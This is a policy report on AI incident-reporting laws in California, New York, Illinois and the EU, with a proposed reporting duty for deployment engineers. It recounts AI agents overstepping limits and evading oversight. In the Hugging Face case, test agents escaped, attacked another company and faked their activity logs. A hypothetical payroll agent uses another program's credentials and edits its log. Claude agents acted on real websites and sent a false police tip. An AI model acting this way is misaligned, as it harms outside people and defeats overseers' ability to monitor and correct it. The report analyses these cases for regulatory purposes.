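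It is less clear whether an affiliate's knowledge counts as the developer's. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) defines an affiliate as a person that controls, is controlled by or shares a controller with another. The law, like Illinois's, uses the term when calculating a developer's revenue, but not in the reporting duty. The revenue of OpenAI's majority-owned deployment company would therefore count towards OpenAI's $500 million threshold, but nothing in the text treats its engineers' knowledge as OpenAI's. Since the drafters defined the term and did not use it in the reporting duty, a court could reasonably conclude that they meant to leave affiliates out. Both states also define a "person" to include a group of persons acting in concert, which might allow a regulator to treat a lab and its deployment arm as one developer. That reading seems strained, because the developer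 is whoever trained the model.

The Illinois law mentions contractors only when describing what auditors must examine. All three states allow members of the public to file reports, so an engineer at a standalone firm such as Ode could file one. The state agencies must review developers' reports, but they can choose whether to review the public's.

The laws' whistleblower provisions are unlikely to help most deployment engineers either. California and Illinois protect "covered employees", those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. California removed contractors from the bill shortly before it passed. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had sought. New York's amended law has no whistleblower provisions,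 according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026).

California's general labour law protects any employee who discloses what they reasonably believe is a violation of the law. That would cover an engineer who reported that a lab had hidden a critical safety incident. It would help much less with a dangerous failure that fell outside the definition of a critical safety incident, because the lab would have had no duty to report it.

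A lab could fill some of these gaps itself. All three states require large developers to publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they identify critical safety incidents. The states can penalise a developer that doesn't follow its own framework, so a lab that promised there to collect reports from its field staff would have to do so, but no state requires that promise. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but they cover the framework and not the separate section on incident reports.

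A California developer's report has to include only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. There is no field for the customer or the site, although location was one of the details most often missing from FDA reports on AI devices. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page directs people to file with the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the state's Office of Emergency Services.

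### The European Union's two sets of rules

Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, which include those used in listed areas such as hiring and credit scoring and many that are part of regulated products such as medical devices. The provider, meaning the company that puts the system on the market or into service under its own name, must report any serious incident to the authorities of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to one of these results:

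- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Under the EU AI Act, a serious injury to one person can make an incident reportable. The harm can be indirect, and the European Commission's draft guidance of September 2025 gives the example of a system that misreads a scan, leading a doctor to make a wrong decision that injures the patient.

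Medical devices are a partial exception. If a high-risk system is a medical device or a safety component of one, Article 73 requires its provider to report only breaches of fundamental-rights obligations. Deaths and injuries fall under the EU's device rules instead, so the maker of a scan-reading system would normally report a patient's injury under those rules.

Under the EU AI Act, a provider must report a serious incident as soon as it establishes a causal link between its AI system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report no later than 15 days after "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident, or 10 days for a death and 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure. The phrase "where applicable" is ambiguous. It may cover only cases in which the deployer has to file the report, or it may mean that the awareness of a deployer,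 such as a hospital, starts the provider's deadline. The second reading would make the Act stricter than the American device rule, under which only the awareness of the manufacturer's own employees counts. The Act does not specify whose awareness within a company counts.

Article 26 also places duties on deployers. A hospital that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it cannot reach the provider, it takes over the duty to report. If the hospital has reason to think that using the system as instructed may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must warn the provider and the authorities and stop using the system. This duty to warn can cover near misses, which American hospitals need not report to anyone when a device is involved. It gives the provider a source of information that does not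 depend on field staff. However, people at the hospital must recognise the danger and write to the company, and the interviews with doctors and nurses suggest many will not.

The EU rule also covers some firms that the state laws leave out. A services firm that builds a high-risk system for a customer and supplies it under its own name can be the provider, no matter who trained the model inside it. The high-risk duties do not apply yet, because the Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products.

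Article 55 of the EU AI Act already applies to providers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Providers must track, document and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets fixed deadlines for these reports and also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, such as a model copying its own weights out of the company.

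| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU high-risk systems (Article 73) | EU largest general-purpose models (Article 55 and code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 | December 2027 or August 2028 | August 2025 |
| Reportable incident | Four kinds of critical safety incident | Same | Same | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations (for medical devices, only this last kind) | Similar harms, plus serious cybersecurity breaches |
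| What starts the deadline | Discovering the incident | Determining that it occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Learning facts that support a reasonable belief | Becoming aware of the incident | Becoming aware of the model's involvement |
| Whose knowledge counts | The developer's; no mention of employees, affiliates or contractors | Same | Same | The provider's or, "where applicable", the deployer's; no mention of employees | The model provider's; the Act does not mention employees |
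| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours | 15 days, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure | 15 days, 10 for a death, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 2 for critical infrastructure |
| Recipient of ordinary reports | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general | National market surveillance authority | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
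| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | Set by member states | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

The EU could fine a model provider with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. The American maximum for a first violation is $1 million, far below both that figure and the maximum for unreported automated-driving crashes.

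### Three events tested against the laws

**An agent deletes a customer's records.** An engineer connects an agent to an insurer's claims system and tells it to archive closed claims, but the agent deletes thousands of open ones. None of the state laws would normally require a report. New York and Illinois count damage to intangible property, which could include data, but only if the damage exceeds $1 billion and results from one of the listed kinds of behaviour. A report might be required if the records belonged to a hospital and a patient was injured because a drug allergy was missing from the file. That could be loss of control causing bodily injury, if carrying out an instruction wrongly counts as loss of control.

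In the EU, the deletion would be reportable under Article 73 if the agent was part of a high-risk system and the harm to property was serious. The deletion probably would not be reportable if the insurer restored everything from a backup the same afternoon. The insurer might separately have to notify the data-protection authority, since losing personal data can be a breach under EU privacy law.

If a hospital pharmacist notices that a model has recommended ten times the right dose and corrects it in time, the state laws don't cover the incident because nobody was hurt. They probably wouldn't cover it even if the patient had died. One death is far below the catastrophic threshold, and bad advice that a doctor chose to follow is hard to describe as loss of control.

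The near miss falls outside Article 73 too. Even a death would normally fall outside it, because software that recommends doses for individual patients is usually a medical device. Its manufacturer would report the death under the EU's device rules, which can also cover near misses. If the system is high-risk, the hospital might also have to warn the provider and the authorities under Article 26. American device law might treat the near miss as a reportable malfunction, and the state AI laws leave that duty in place. But a general-purpose assistant that a hospital has adapted for its own use may not be a device.

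**An agent works around a restriction and hides it.** A bank bars an agent from its payroll database. The agent gets in with another program's credentials and edits its activity log. On a plain reading, the event is not reportable, because the deception category covers deception of the *developer* to subvert the *developer's* controls, and this agent deceived the bank and evaded the bank's restriction.

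The engineer's employer could matter here. If an engineer from the lab had built the restriction and was monitoring the log, the lab could hardly deny that the agent had subverted its controls. If an engineer from a consultancy had built the same restriction, it would belong to the consultancy or the bank, not the lab. Even in the first case, the lab would have to report only if the episode demonstrated materially increased catastrophic risk, and the lab itself would judge whether it did.

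| Event | Three state laws | EU Article 73 | EU Article 55 and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes a customer's records | Outside, unless the result is catastrophic or loss of control injures someone | Reportable if the system is high-risk and the harm is serious | Reportable if the harm is serious |
| Harmful advice caught in time | Outside | Outside, but device law may require a report, and the hospital may have to warn the provider and authorities | Outside |
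| Agent evades a restriction and hides it | Reportable only if it deceives the developer, outside a test for such behaviour, and materially increases catastrophic risk | Outside, unless a listed harm follows | Outside, unless serious harm or a serious cybersecurity breach follows |

A deployment engineer could plausibly see any of these three events in an ordinary month, but in their basic form, the state AI laws would not require an American developer to report them.

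### Filings by December 2026

Outsiders cannot tell how many incidents developers have reported to California. The state exempts the reports from its public records law, and the Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first annual summary until January 2027. That summary will be anonymised and aggregated, so it may contain little detail if only a handful of companies have filed. New York's first summary is due from January 2028 and Illinois's by January 2029.

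The state has, however, given its view on one major case. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal cybersecurity test, gained internet access and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported in September that about 1,200 agents had found a shared message board and about 700 had joined the attack. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

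This is clearly right for most of the definition, since nobody was injured and the damage was far below $1 billion. The deception part is more debatable, because the agents faked parts of their own activity logs, which looks like a deceptive technique against the developer's monitoring. This happened during an evaluation, but the law exempts only evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior", and a test of hacking skill is not obviously designed to elicit false logs. The state could still have reasoned that the episode did not materially increase catastrophic risk, but Mission Local's account does not include the office's reasoning on this point.

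The public learned the details from OpenAI and from outside investigators it had invited. OpenAI limited the investigators to events between 26 June and 13 July, although it had detected irregular activity in May, and they agreed not to examine how well the company had responded. A mandatory report might not have contained more, but OpenAI would have had to make one.

Mission Local reported that SB 53 did not cover later disclosures of unauthorised access by agents from Anthropic and Meta either. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying" with the law. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, has alleged that OpenAI broke the law. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the allegation concerns unpublished risk assessments,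 not incident reports.

### Why the definitions are narrow

SB 53 succeeds SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same senator, Scott Wiener, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom then commissioned a group of experts, who recommended combining mandatory reports from developers with voluntary reports from the organisations and people using their models. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection discusses this under the heading "Adverse Event Reporting", a term device regulators also use. The experts also advised legislators to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what society already accepts from older technologies such as search engines. The committee justifies the list of catastrophic behaviours on this basis, because each would once have required an expert.

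Legislators narrowed the bill further in response to opposition. They made some kinds of critical safety incident count only if they cause harm, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and dropped independent audits. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, attributes the weakening to lobbying by the technology industry.

Three industry groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, still objected. They wrote that a developer may not know all the facts within 15 days, that $1 million was excessive for a possible paperwork error, and that developers should not answer for models that unaffiliated companies had substantially modified. The first objection is weak because the law lets developers amend a report later. The third is stronger for deployment work, where a failure may come from code the lab has never seen, but it is more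 a reason to decide carefully who must report than a reason to leave the failure unreported.

Anthropic supported the bill, writing that it relied on disclosure and avoided the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, who sponsored the Illinois law, spoke of a responsibility to confront catastrophic risks, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats' *Edly-Allen's landmark AI safety law to address catastrophic risks*. After the Hugging Face attack, California's Office of Emergency Services defended the reporting threshold, saying the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

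The FDA's old backlog of malfunction reports and NHTSA's decision to stop requiring reports of some minor collisions both suggest that a regulator can receive more reports than it can use. An emergency-management office would struggle to handle reports of every mistake that a widely used model makes.

Critics answer that the threshold excludes warning signs as well as trivial events. New York's original bill had a broader definition, which covered incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm", according to the text published by the New York State Senate. Examples included a model acting on its own in ways the user had not requested, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*. The agent that broke into the payroll database would have fit this definition much better, because the definition did not depend on whom the agent deceived, but the developer would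 still have had to link the episode to critical harm. The original bill also had penalties of up to $10 million, and $30 million for repeat violations.

Wiener told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face attack. Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman behind the RAISE Act, also called Newsom's veto a mistake, arguing that governments should plan their response to a national-security threat before an attack happens. OpenAI's leaders had opposed SB 1047, but in August 2026 the company asked California to amend SB 53 to "expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*).

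Newsom objected that SB 1047 took no account of whether an AI system operated in a high-risk environment or made critical decisions. The same objection applies to SB 53, the law he signed instead, because its definition of an incident is the same for a model in an intensive care unit as for a model that writes advertisements.

The narrow definition also fits poorly with the law's purpose. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, explains that SB 53 is meant to generate evidence about AI risks for future policy. It argues that California will need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. If an attack by 700 agents on another company is not reportable, the state's first summary may contain very little of that evidence.

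## A reporting duty for AI deployment engineers, worked through

Several published designs for AI incident reporting come close to a duty on deployment engineers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) compares reporting in nine American industries and suggests, as one option, separate channels for different classes of industry employee. Its example is the American aviation regulator, which runs at least eight voluntary programmes for pilots, flight attendants, technicians and other staff. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* (2024) that the law require organisations to report certain incidents, that everyone else have voluntary channels, and that an independent agency investigate significant cases. Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) proposes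 collecting reports from developers and downstream users, in a system that starts small and grows. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) focuses on the evidence investigators need to work out why an agent failed.

The main recommendations of these four designs do not single out deployment engineers, though someone may well have proposed a reporting duty for them elsewhere. The duty described below is this report's own construction, combining parts of these designs with parts of the device and car rules. A legislature could reasonably choose different deadlines and thresholds.

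### The terms of the duty

| Part | Rule in the model duty |
|---|---|
| Engineers covered | Anyone who builds, runs or maintains an AI system inside a customer's organisation on a vendor's behalf, including contractors |
| Whose knowledge counts | A developer knows what its own engineers know, and what the engineers of companies it controls know. An independent partner must tell the developer within two working days |
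| Internal log | Failures that harmed someone or got past the checks meant to catch them, and any evasion of a restriction, within one working day |
| Reports to the regulator | Serious harm of the kinds listed in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, and cases in which an agent entered a system that was off limits or hid what it did. Counts of all other log entries every quarter |
| Reports to a separate safety office | Near misses that would be likely to cause serious harm if they happened again |
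| Who decides | An incident unit outside sales and delivery |
| Deadline | 15 calendar days from the engineer's knowledge, or 72 hours from the incident unit's knowledge if other people are still in danger |
| Protection | A ban on retaliation, and a right to go straight to the regulator |
| Audit | A yearly comparison of support tickets, logs and code fixes with the reports filed |

As in the device rule, the duty falls on companies, not on individual engineers. OpenAI's majority-owned deployment company would count as part of OpenAI. Ode and IBM would not, so they would have to pass on what their engineers saw to the developer, much as an importer of medical devices must tell the manufacturer. Ode also uses rivals' models, so it would have to identify the model involved and tell its developer. The partner and the developer would both be responsible for reporting, but one report would be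 enough, as under the order on automated-driving crashes. Without a rule for partners, a lab could reduce its reporting duty by moving its engineers to a separate firm.

The log has to record what device technicians' notes often leave out. The engineer would write down what the customer was using the system for, what the system did, what happened to the person or record affected, how someone noticed the problem, and what the engineer changed. The vendor would also keep the three kinds of evidence that Ezell and colleagues identify: the agent's activity logs, documentation of the system, and information about the tools it used. They describe a customer-support agent that normally looks up past orders but gives generic advice whenever a limit on requests blocks the lookup. Each answer looks acceptable by itself, but an engineer who knows about the limit can see that the agent is failing.

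The hardest part to draft is the line between a failure and an ordinary error, since an AI system usually has no specification to settle it. The model duty therefore depends on which check caught the error. If a loan officer reviews every recommendation and rejects a bad one, the review worked and the engineer need not log the error. If the officer approves it and the applicant's complaint reveals the error, the engineer should log it because it got past the planned check. This test is weak when a reviewer approves nearly everything, because that reviewer is barely checking. The auditor would therefore have to look at how many errors the reviewers catch.

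Near misses would go to a separate safety office because Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely work both for learning from mistakes and for punishing them. People are less willing to tell a regulator about mistakes if it can fine them. American aviation solved this by having NASA, which does not regulate airlines, run its main voluntary scheme. NASA removes names from the reports, and the regulator generally cannot use the reports for enforcement. The scheme has received more than two million reports since 1975. But a railway scheme modelled on it attracted only 23 of about 800 companies, and some of those left. AI developers have no stronger reason than railways to volunteer, so the model duty would make near-miss reports compulsory. The safety office could not punish a company for a near miss, but the regulator could fine the company for failing to report one.

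The incident unit would record a reason whenever it decided not to report, and would tell the engineer the outcome. The first report could be short, since Wei and Heim suggest that companies report severe incidents soon after discovering them and add the details later.

Suppose the prior-authorisation system attaches the wrong patient's test results to a request, and an engineer from the model's developer notices on Monday 1 March 2027. The log entry is due on Tuesday. The incident unit asks the clinic what happened to the patient. If the refusal delayed treatment and the patient became seriously ill, the report must reach the regulator by 16 March. If the clinic spotted the mistake by chance and resubmitted the request that afternoon, the safety office gets a near-miss report by the same date, provided a recurrence would be likely to cause serious harm. If the unit realises on Thursday 4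 March that thirty other clinics use the same faulty code and their patients are in danger, it must report by Sunday 7 March.

Anonymity would do little to protect the engineer. Deployment teams are small, so a report that identifies the site almost identifies the person who noticed the failure. Wei and Heim cite evidence that fear of reprisal is a main reason why individuals don't report, and that it persists even in anonymous systems. The engineer therefore needs legal protection. It would extend to affiliates' staff and contractors. The whistleblower provisions in current state AI laws leave out most of these workers. An engineer who received no reasoned decision within 30 days could take the matter to the regulator. Engineers would face no personal penalty for misjudging an event in good faith.

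### How large an audit has to be

An auditor would look for failures that the vendor recorded as something else, as BD did with repair notes and complaints. Suppose a vendor receives 40,000 support tickets a year and has filed 20 reports based on them. The auditor reads 400 tickets at random and finds two that describe a reportable event. At that rate of 0.5%, the 40,000 tickets would include 200 reportable events, and the vendor would have reported only one in ten.

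But two cases are too few to conclude much. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 24 events to about 720, so the vendor might have reported nearly everything or almost nothing. If the auditor reads 4,000 tickets and finds 20 reportable events, the estimate is still 200, but the interval narrows to roughly 120 to 310. Reading 4,000 tickets at a minute each takes about 67 hours. An AI model could sort them first, if the auditor also reads a random sample of the tickets it filtered out.

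Another weakness of support tickets is that a company can discourage staff from writing them, so the audit would include code fixes. An engineer who repairs a customer's system normally leaves a record of the change, even if nobody opened a ticket. An auditor would have reason to ask about an unexplained fix to the code that matches patients with test results.

### From 1,000 failures to 15 reports

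The figures below are assumptions, because nobody has measured how many serious failures deployment engineers see. They start with 1,000 failures that the model duty would cover if somebody noticed them. Each of the last two columns changes only one step.

| Step | Assumed share | Failures left | Reports if this share rises by 10 points | Reports if this step is perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An engineer is present | 20% | 200 | 22.5 | 75 |
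| The engineer sees the failure | 60% | 120 | 17.5 | 25 |
| The engineer recognises it as a safety matter | 50% | 60 | 18 | 30 |
| The engineer escalates it | 50% | 30 | 18 | 30 |
| The company files a report | 50% | 15 | 18 | 30 |

Only 15 of the 1,000 failures become reports. Putting engineers in more places would add the most reports, because engineer coverage is the smallest share, but it would also cost the most. Raising coverage from 20% to 30% could take 50% more engineers, and no legislature is likely to require companies to hire them. A reporting duty can improve the last three steps through training, a simple form, protection from reprisals and audits, which are all fairly inexpensive.

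These measures work better together. If recognition alone rises from 50% to 80%, the number of reports goes from 15 to 24, because engineers still tell the company about only half of the incidents they recognise, and the company still files reports on only half of those. If all three shares rise to 80%, there are 61 reports. Even at 100%, there would be only 120.

Counting reports understates the benefit, because several failures may have the same cause and a regulator needs to hear of it only once. Suppose one fault causes 50 of the failures at different customers. If each failure has a 1.5% chance of being reported, and the chances are independent, the regulator has a 53% chance of receiving at least one report. If the chance of each failure being reported rises to 6.1%, as in the improved figures, the regulator's chance rises to 96%. For a fault that causes a single failure, it is only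 6.1%. Field reports should therefore be much better at revealing common faults than rare ones.

The chances would not be independent. If engineers at one site regard a fault as normal, their colleagues elsewhere probably do too, which would make the 96% too high. The figure could also be too low, because a failure that injures someone is easier to recognise and harder to ignore than the average one.

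The assumption that engineers are present for 20% of serious failures is probably too high. If engineers reach only one customer in 2,000, as in the earlier estimate for OpenAI, those customers would need to have 400 times their proportional share of serious failures. Serious failures are likely to be somewhat concentrated among those customers, and consultancies add more engineers. But if the true figure were 2%, the estimate would fall from 15 reports to 1.5, and the improved figures would give only about six. The case for the duty is more sensitive to this number than to any other, and a vendor could estimate it by checking its incident records for which customers had an engineer at the time.

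### What engineers can add

Deployment engineers are among the few people who understand the system, can see the customer's records, and often have to repair failures.

Aviation gives some idea of how much one more group of reporters contributes. Wei and Heim cite a study of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in which employees of the air traffic organisation supplied 7% of the reports in the regulator's database and added information to another 7% that came from elsewhere. Their contribution to the count was modest, but most airlines and airports already had good reason to report such collisions, and the study put the overall reporting rate at 91%. AI incidents are reported at a much lower rate, so engineers might add proportionately more.

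Deployment engineers would probably add most by reporting near misses. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, 82% of reported safety incidents harmed nobody and fewer than 1% caused major harm. If AI failures follow a similar pattern, laws that require reports only after death, injury or enormous damage will miss most of the available warnings. The affected customer has little reason to tell anyone about a near miss, and there is no victim to complain, but an engineer will often hear of it because somebody wants the system fixed.

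Compulsory reporting could also change what companies do before anything fails. Wei and Heim cite research on American laws that require firms to report data breaches to state attorneys general. These laws reduced consumers' identity theft complaints by about 10% on average, possibly because firms took more care. The effect may be smaller for AI because an AI failure is harder to define than a data breach.

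### Pay and confidentiality

An engineer who reports a failure may damage the project that their bonus or promotion depends on. Their employer may have the same conflict of interest. A firm paid for results, as Ode wants to be, has a reason to describe a failure as a minor defect that it has already fixed.

The model duty deals with part of this by taking the decision away from the people who run the project. An employer could also exclude incident reports from an engineer's performance review and treat deliberate failure to log as misconduct. It should not pay a bonus for each report, which would only encourage engineers to file trivial ones. Charging for results also helps in one way, because the vendor and customer have to agree on how to measure them and so produce records of how often the system is wrong. But no rule on bonuses removes an engineer's wish to stay on good terms with people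 they work beside every day. Device representatives told researchers that they hesitated to refuse surgeons for the same reason.

Confidentiality obligations can also prevent reporting. A bank's contract may forbid the vendor to disclose anything about the bank's systems, and a hospital has to protect patients' records. A statute can override the contract for reports to a regulator if it does so expressly, and the report need not name patients or include commercial data. It should name the customer, in confidence, because a failure can be impossible to understand without knowing where the system was used. The vendor could state in every contract that nothing in it prevents either party from reporting a safety incident to the authorities, so that engineers don't have to guess whether they are allowed to report.

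Companies may also worry that reports will be used against them in court. According to Wei and Heim, firms that fear litigation may deliberately keep fewer records, and in one survey 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report if the law kept their reports out of court proceedings. Protecting every report would go too far, since people harmed by an AI system may need the evidence. A narrower rule could protect near-miss reports but leave the underlying logs available to the courts. The vendor would then gain nothing by calling a harmful event a near miss, because a court could still see from the logs what happened.

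### Customers who say less

A customer that knows its vendor must report failures may tell the engineer less, as hospitals in Israel did when they feared legal action. The risk is somewhat smaller with AI systems, because a deployment engineer can read much of the evidence in the logs, while a device representative who was not in the room has to rely on what the nurse says. But the logs may show that a clerk approved a wrong decision without showing that the clerk had 400 others to approve that morning.

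The vendor can reduce the loss by leaving individual users' names out of reports and telling customers what it did with the information. It should also explain the duty before work begins. Some customers will still restrict what the engineer can see or hire their own staff to do the work. The duty should apply to any firm that does this kind of work in high-risk settings, because if it covered only the largest labs, customers with something to hide could choose a smaller vendor.

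### Disputed causes

Vendors will object that they should not have to report failures that somebody else caused. An agent might send a payment to the wrong account because the model misread an invoice, because the bank's database held an old account number, or because the engineer's code mixed up two suppliers. Ezell and colleagues treat an incident as the result of a chain of causes. They distinguish system factors, such as training and design, from contextual factors, such as faulty tools or poor information, and from cognitive errors, in which the agent misunderstands something or decides badly, but one incident can involve all three.

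That is a good reason not to ask for a verdict within 15 days. Under the model duty, the vendor reports what the whole system did and adds the cause when it knows it. The report would not be an admission of fault. A vendor may still suffer if journalists or investors treat it as one, and a customer with messy data could make a careful vendor look careless. Publishing only totals, at least at first, would limit this damage but make it harder for outsiders to check what companies had reported.

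### A flood of trivial reports

The number of reports depends mostly on the reporting threshold. Suppose 5,000 engineers each log two failures a week for 48 weeks a year, which gives 480,000 entries. If 1% need an individual report, the authorities receive 4,800 a year, or about 92 a week, which ten reviewers could read with some care. If nervous companies reported every entry instead, each reviewer would face 48,000 a year, and the important reports would wait in a backlog like the FDA's in the 1990s.

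The quarterly counts are meant to make this less likely, because a company can show that it has recorded a minor failure without sending a description. Clear definitions would help too, although companies can use any exemption to avoid reporting. Some American states exempted encrypted data from their breach-reporting laws, and Wei and Heim write that companies then did not report breaches in which thieves had also taken the key. Complaints about data breaches fell by about 13% in states that closed the loophole.

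Duplicate reporting could be as much of a burden as the volume of reports. When Wei and Heim wrote, 22 federal agencies already had at least 45 requirements in force for reporting cybersecurity incidents. A vendor with an engineer in a hospital might have to report one event to a state AI office, the FDA and a privacy regulator. The US Coast Guard's National Response Center is a simpler arrangement. Companies report oil spills, railway accidents and other emergencies to this one place, and its staff pass the reports to the right agency.

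### Customers without an engineer

Most customers have no deployment engineer, and no change to the duty would solve that problem. On the assumptions above, 800 of the 1,000 failures happen where no engineer is present, and the real number may be higher. Small businesses, schools and people using AI at home would benefit only when a fault they encountered also occurred at a large customer.

The duty could even make the gap slightly worse. A vendor can avoid learning about failures by ending engagements sooner or giving the work to the customer's own staff, as Cohere already aims to do for other reasons. A regulator could discourage early exits by requiring the vendor to leave behind a named contact and a working way to report failures. The duty should also cover what engineers learn from former customers, since an engineer who built a system may answer questions about it for years afterward.

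### What log monitoring finds

Companies can search logs where they have no field staff, and Anthropic's 2026 disclosures show both the reach and the delays of this method. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes cases in which Claude worked around restrictions or acted on real websites when it should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and told the agencies concerned and the White House.

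In one test, on 18 July, a model sent a false tip about an unsolved homicide to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic discovered this 72 days later, on 28 September, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch. The company told the police in the second week of October, and they called the delay unacceptable. The website had marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), an Associated Press report. The police therefore did not know about the failure and could not have reported it, and no deployment engineer was there to see it.

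A 15-day deadline that began when an employee learned of the tip would have made no difference, because it would have expired on 13 October, and Anthropic had told the police and published its account by the 9th. If the log's existence had counted as knowledge, the deadline would have been 2 August, eight weeks before anyone at the company knew. That seems too strict for a company with hundreds of millions of logs, and it would give companies a reason to keep fewer. A duty to search retained logs at fixed intervals would address the 72-day delay more directly.

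Searches also find only what people look for, in the files they choose. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 test transcripts, after which the company identified three cases of unauthorised access to outside systems. The scan missed a set of transcripts from tests that also had internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluator, and found a fourth case in them, from January. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, or 1.9%, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four cases and no others as serious.

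This is reassuring evidence about the four cases, and few human workforces could read 9.2 million documents. But the January case went unnoticed for about seven months because it was in files that nobody had included. Anthropic found the police tip 19 days after publishing the results of the large search. It regards the tip and the other cases in its October account as much less severe, so the two results do not conflict. They show that a search for the worst incidents can leave out lesser ones that the people affected still consider serious.

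Outside testers can do some of the same work without relying on the developer's files. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) discusses a test by the British government's AI Security Institute, which published its own report in August. In 9 of the institute's 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

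All the incidents in this group happened in tests or during the company's own use of its models, so requiring deployment engineers to report incidents would not have revealed any of them. But many failures show up only in a customer's records, not in the lab's logs. Engineers could help detect these by setting up monitoring inside the customer's systems. CSET likewise recommends exploring automated collection of technical and contextual information about incidents.

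Cross (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site* that the October cases also prompted a White House task force to tell AI companies to disclose unauthorised behaviour by their agents immediately, which it called "not optional". If the report is right, the demand would cover many incidents that fall outside the state laws, but somebody at the company would still have to notice them.

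### Customers, the public and whistleblowers

Customers see many failures that never appear in a lab's logs, but they tend to report them to the company they deal with directly. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a problem with a product had told the retailer or service provider, 26% the manufacturer and only 10% a government agency. For an AI system, the company the customer deals with may be a consultancy or a software firm that uses several developers' models. The developer may never hear about a complaint unless that firm has to pass it on, which is another reason to include partners in the duty. Some developers have no way for users to report harm, and some existing forms do not include a question about what the harm was.

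Members of the public can report failures that neither the vendor nor its customer wants to discuss. Several public databases collect such reports, largely from volunteers and the press. They show what kinds of harm occur but rarely contain enough detail to explain a particular incident. Ezell and colleagues point out that the databases leave out sensitive evidence such as an agent's written reasoning or its browsing history. Members of the public also may not know that an AI system was involved, for example when one wrongly refuses them a loan.

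Whistleblowers matter most when a company conceals what it knows, as with Ancure, whose maker filed only about 6% of the reports it owed. But they take a personal risk, so a regulator can't expect them to come forward regularly.

| Channel | Failures it is well placed to find | Failures it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Deployment engineers | Errors in a customer's work, near misses, faults in the connection between a model and other software | Anything at a customer without an engineer |
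| Log monitoring | Forbidden actions by agents, patterns across many uses | Harm that appears only in the customer's records, and logs outside the search |
| Outside testers | Dangerous behaviour under test conditions | Failures specific to one customer's setup |
| Customers | Harm to their own work and clients | Near misses, and errors they take for normal |
| The public | Visible harm, including harm that companies deny | Causes, and decisions that people do not know an AI system made |
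| Whistleblowers | Deliberate concealment | Failures that nobody inside has recognised |

With more than one channel, a regulator could also estimate how many failures none of them catch. Suppose engineers at a group of customers log 60 serious failures in a year, automatic monitoring at the same customers finds 100, and 20 appear on both lists. The engineers caught 20 of the 100 failures that monitoring found, or one in five. If they caught the same share of all failures, there were about 300 in total, of which the two channels together found 140. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake similarly, by marking some and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch. The estimate would probably be too low, because obvious failures are likely to appear on both lists and subtle ones on neither.
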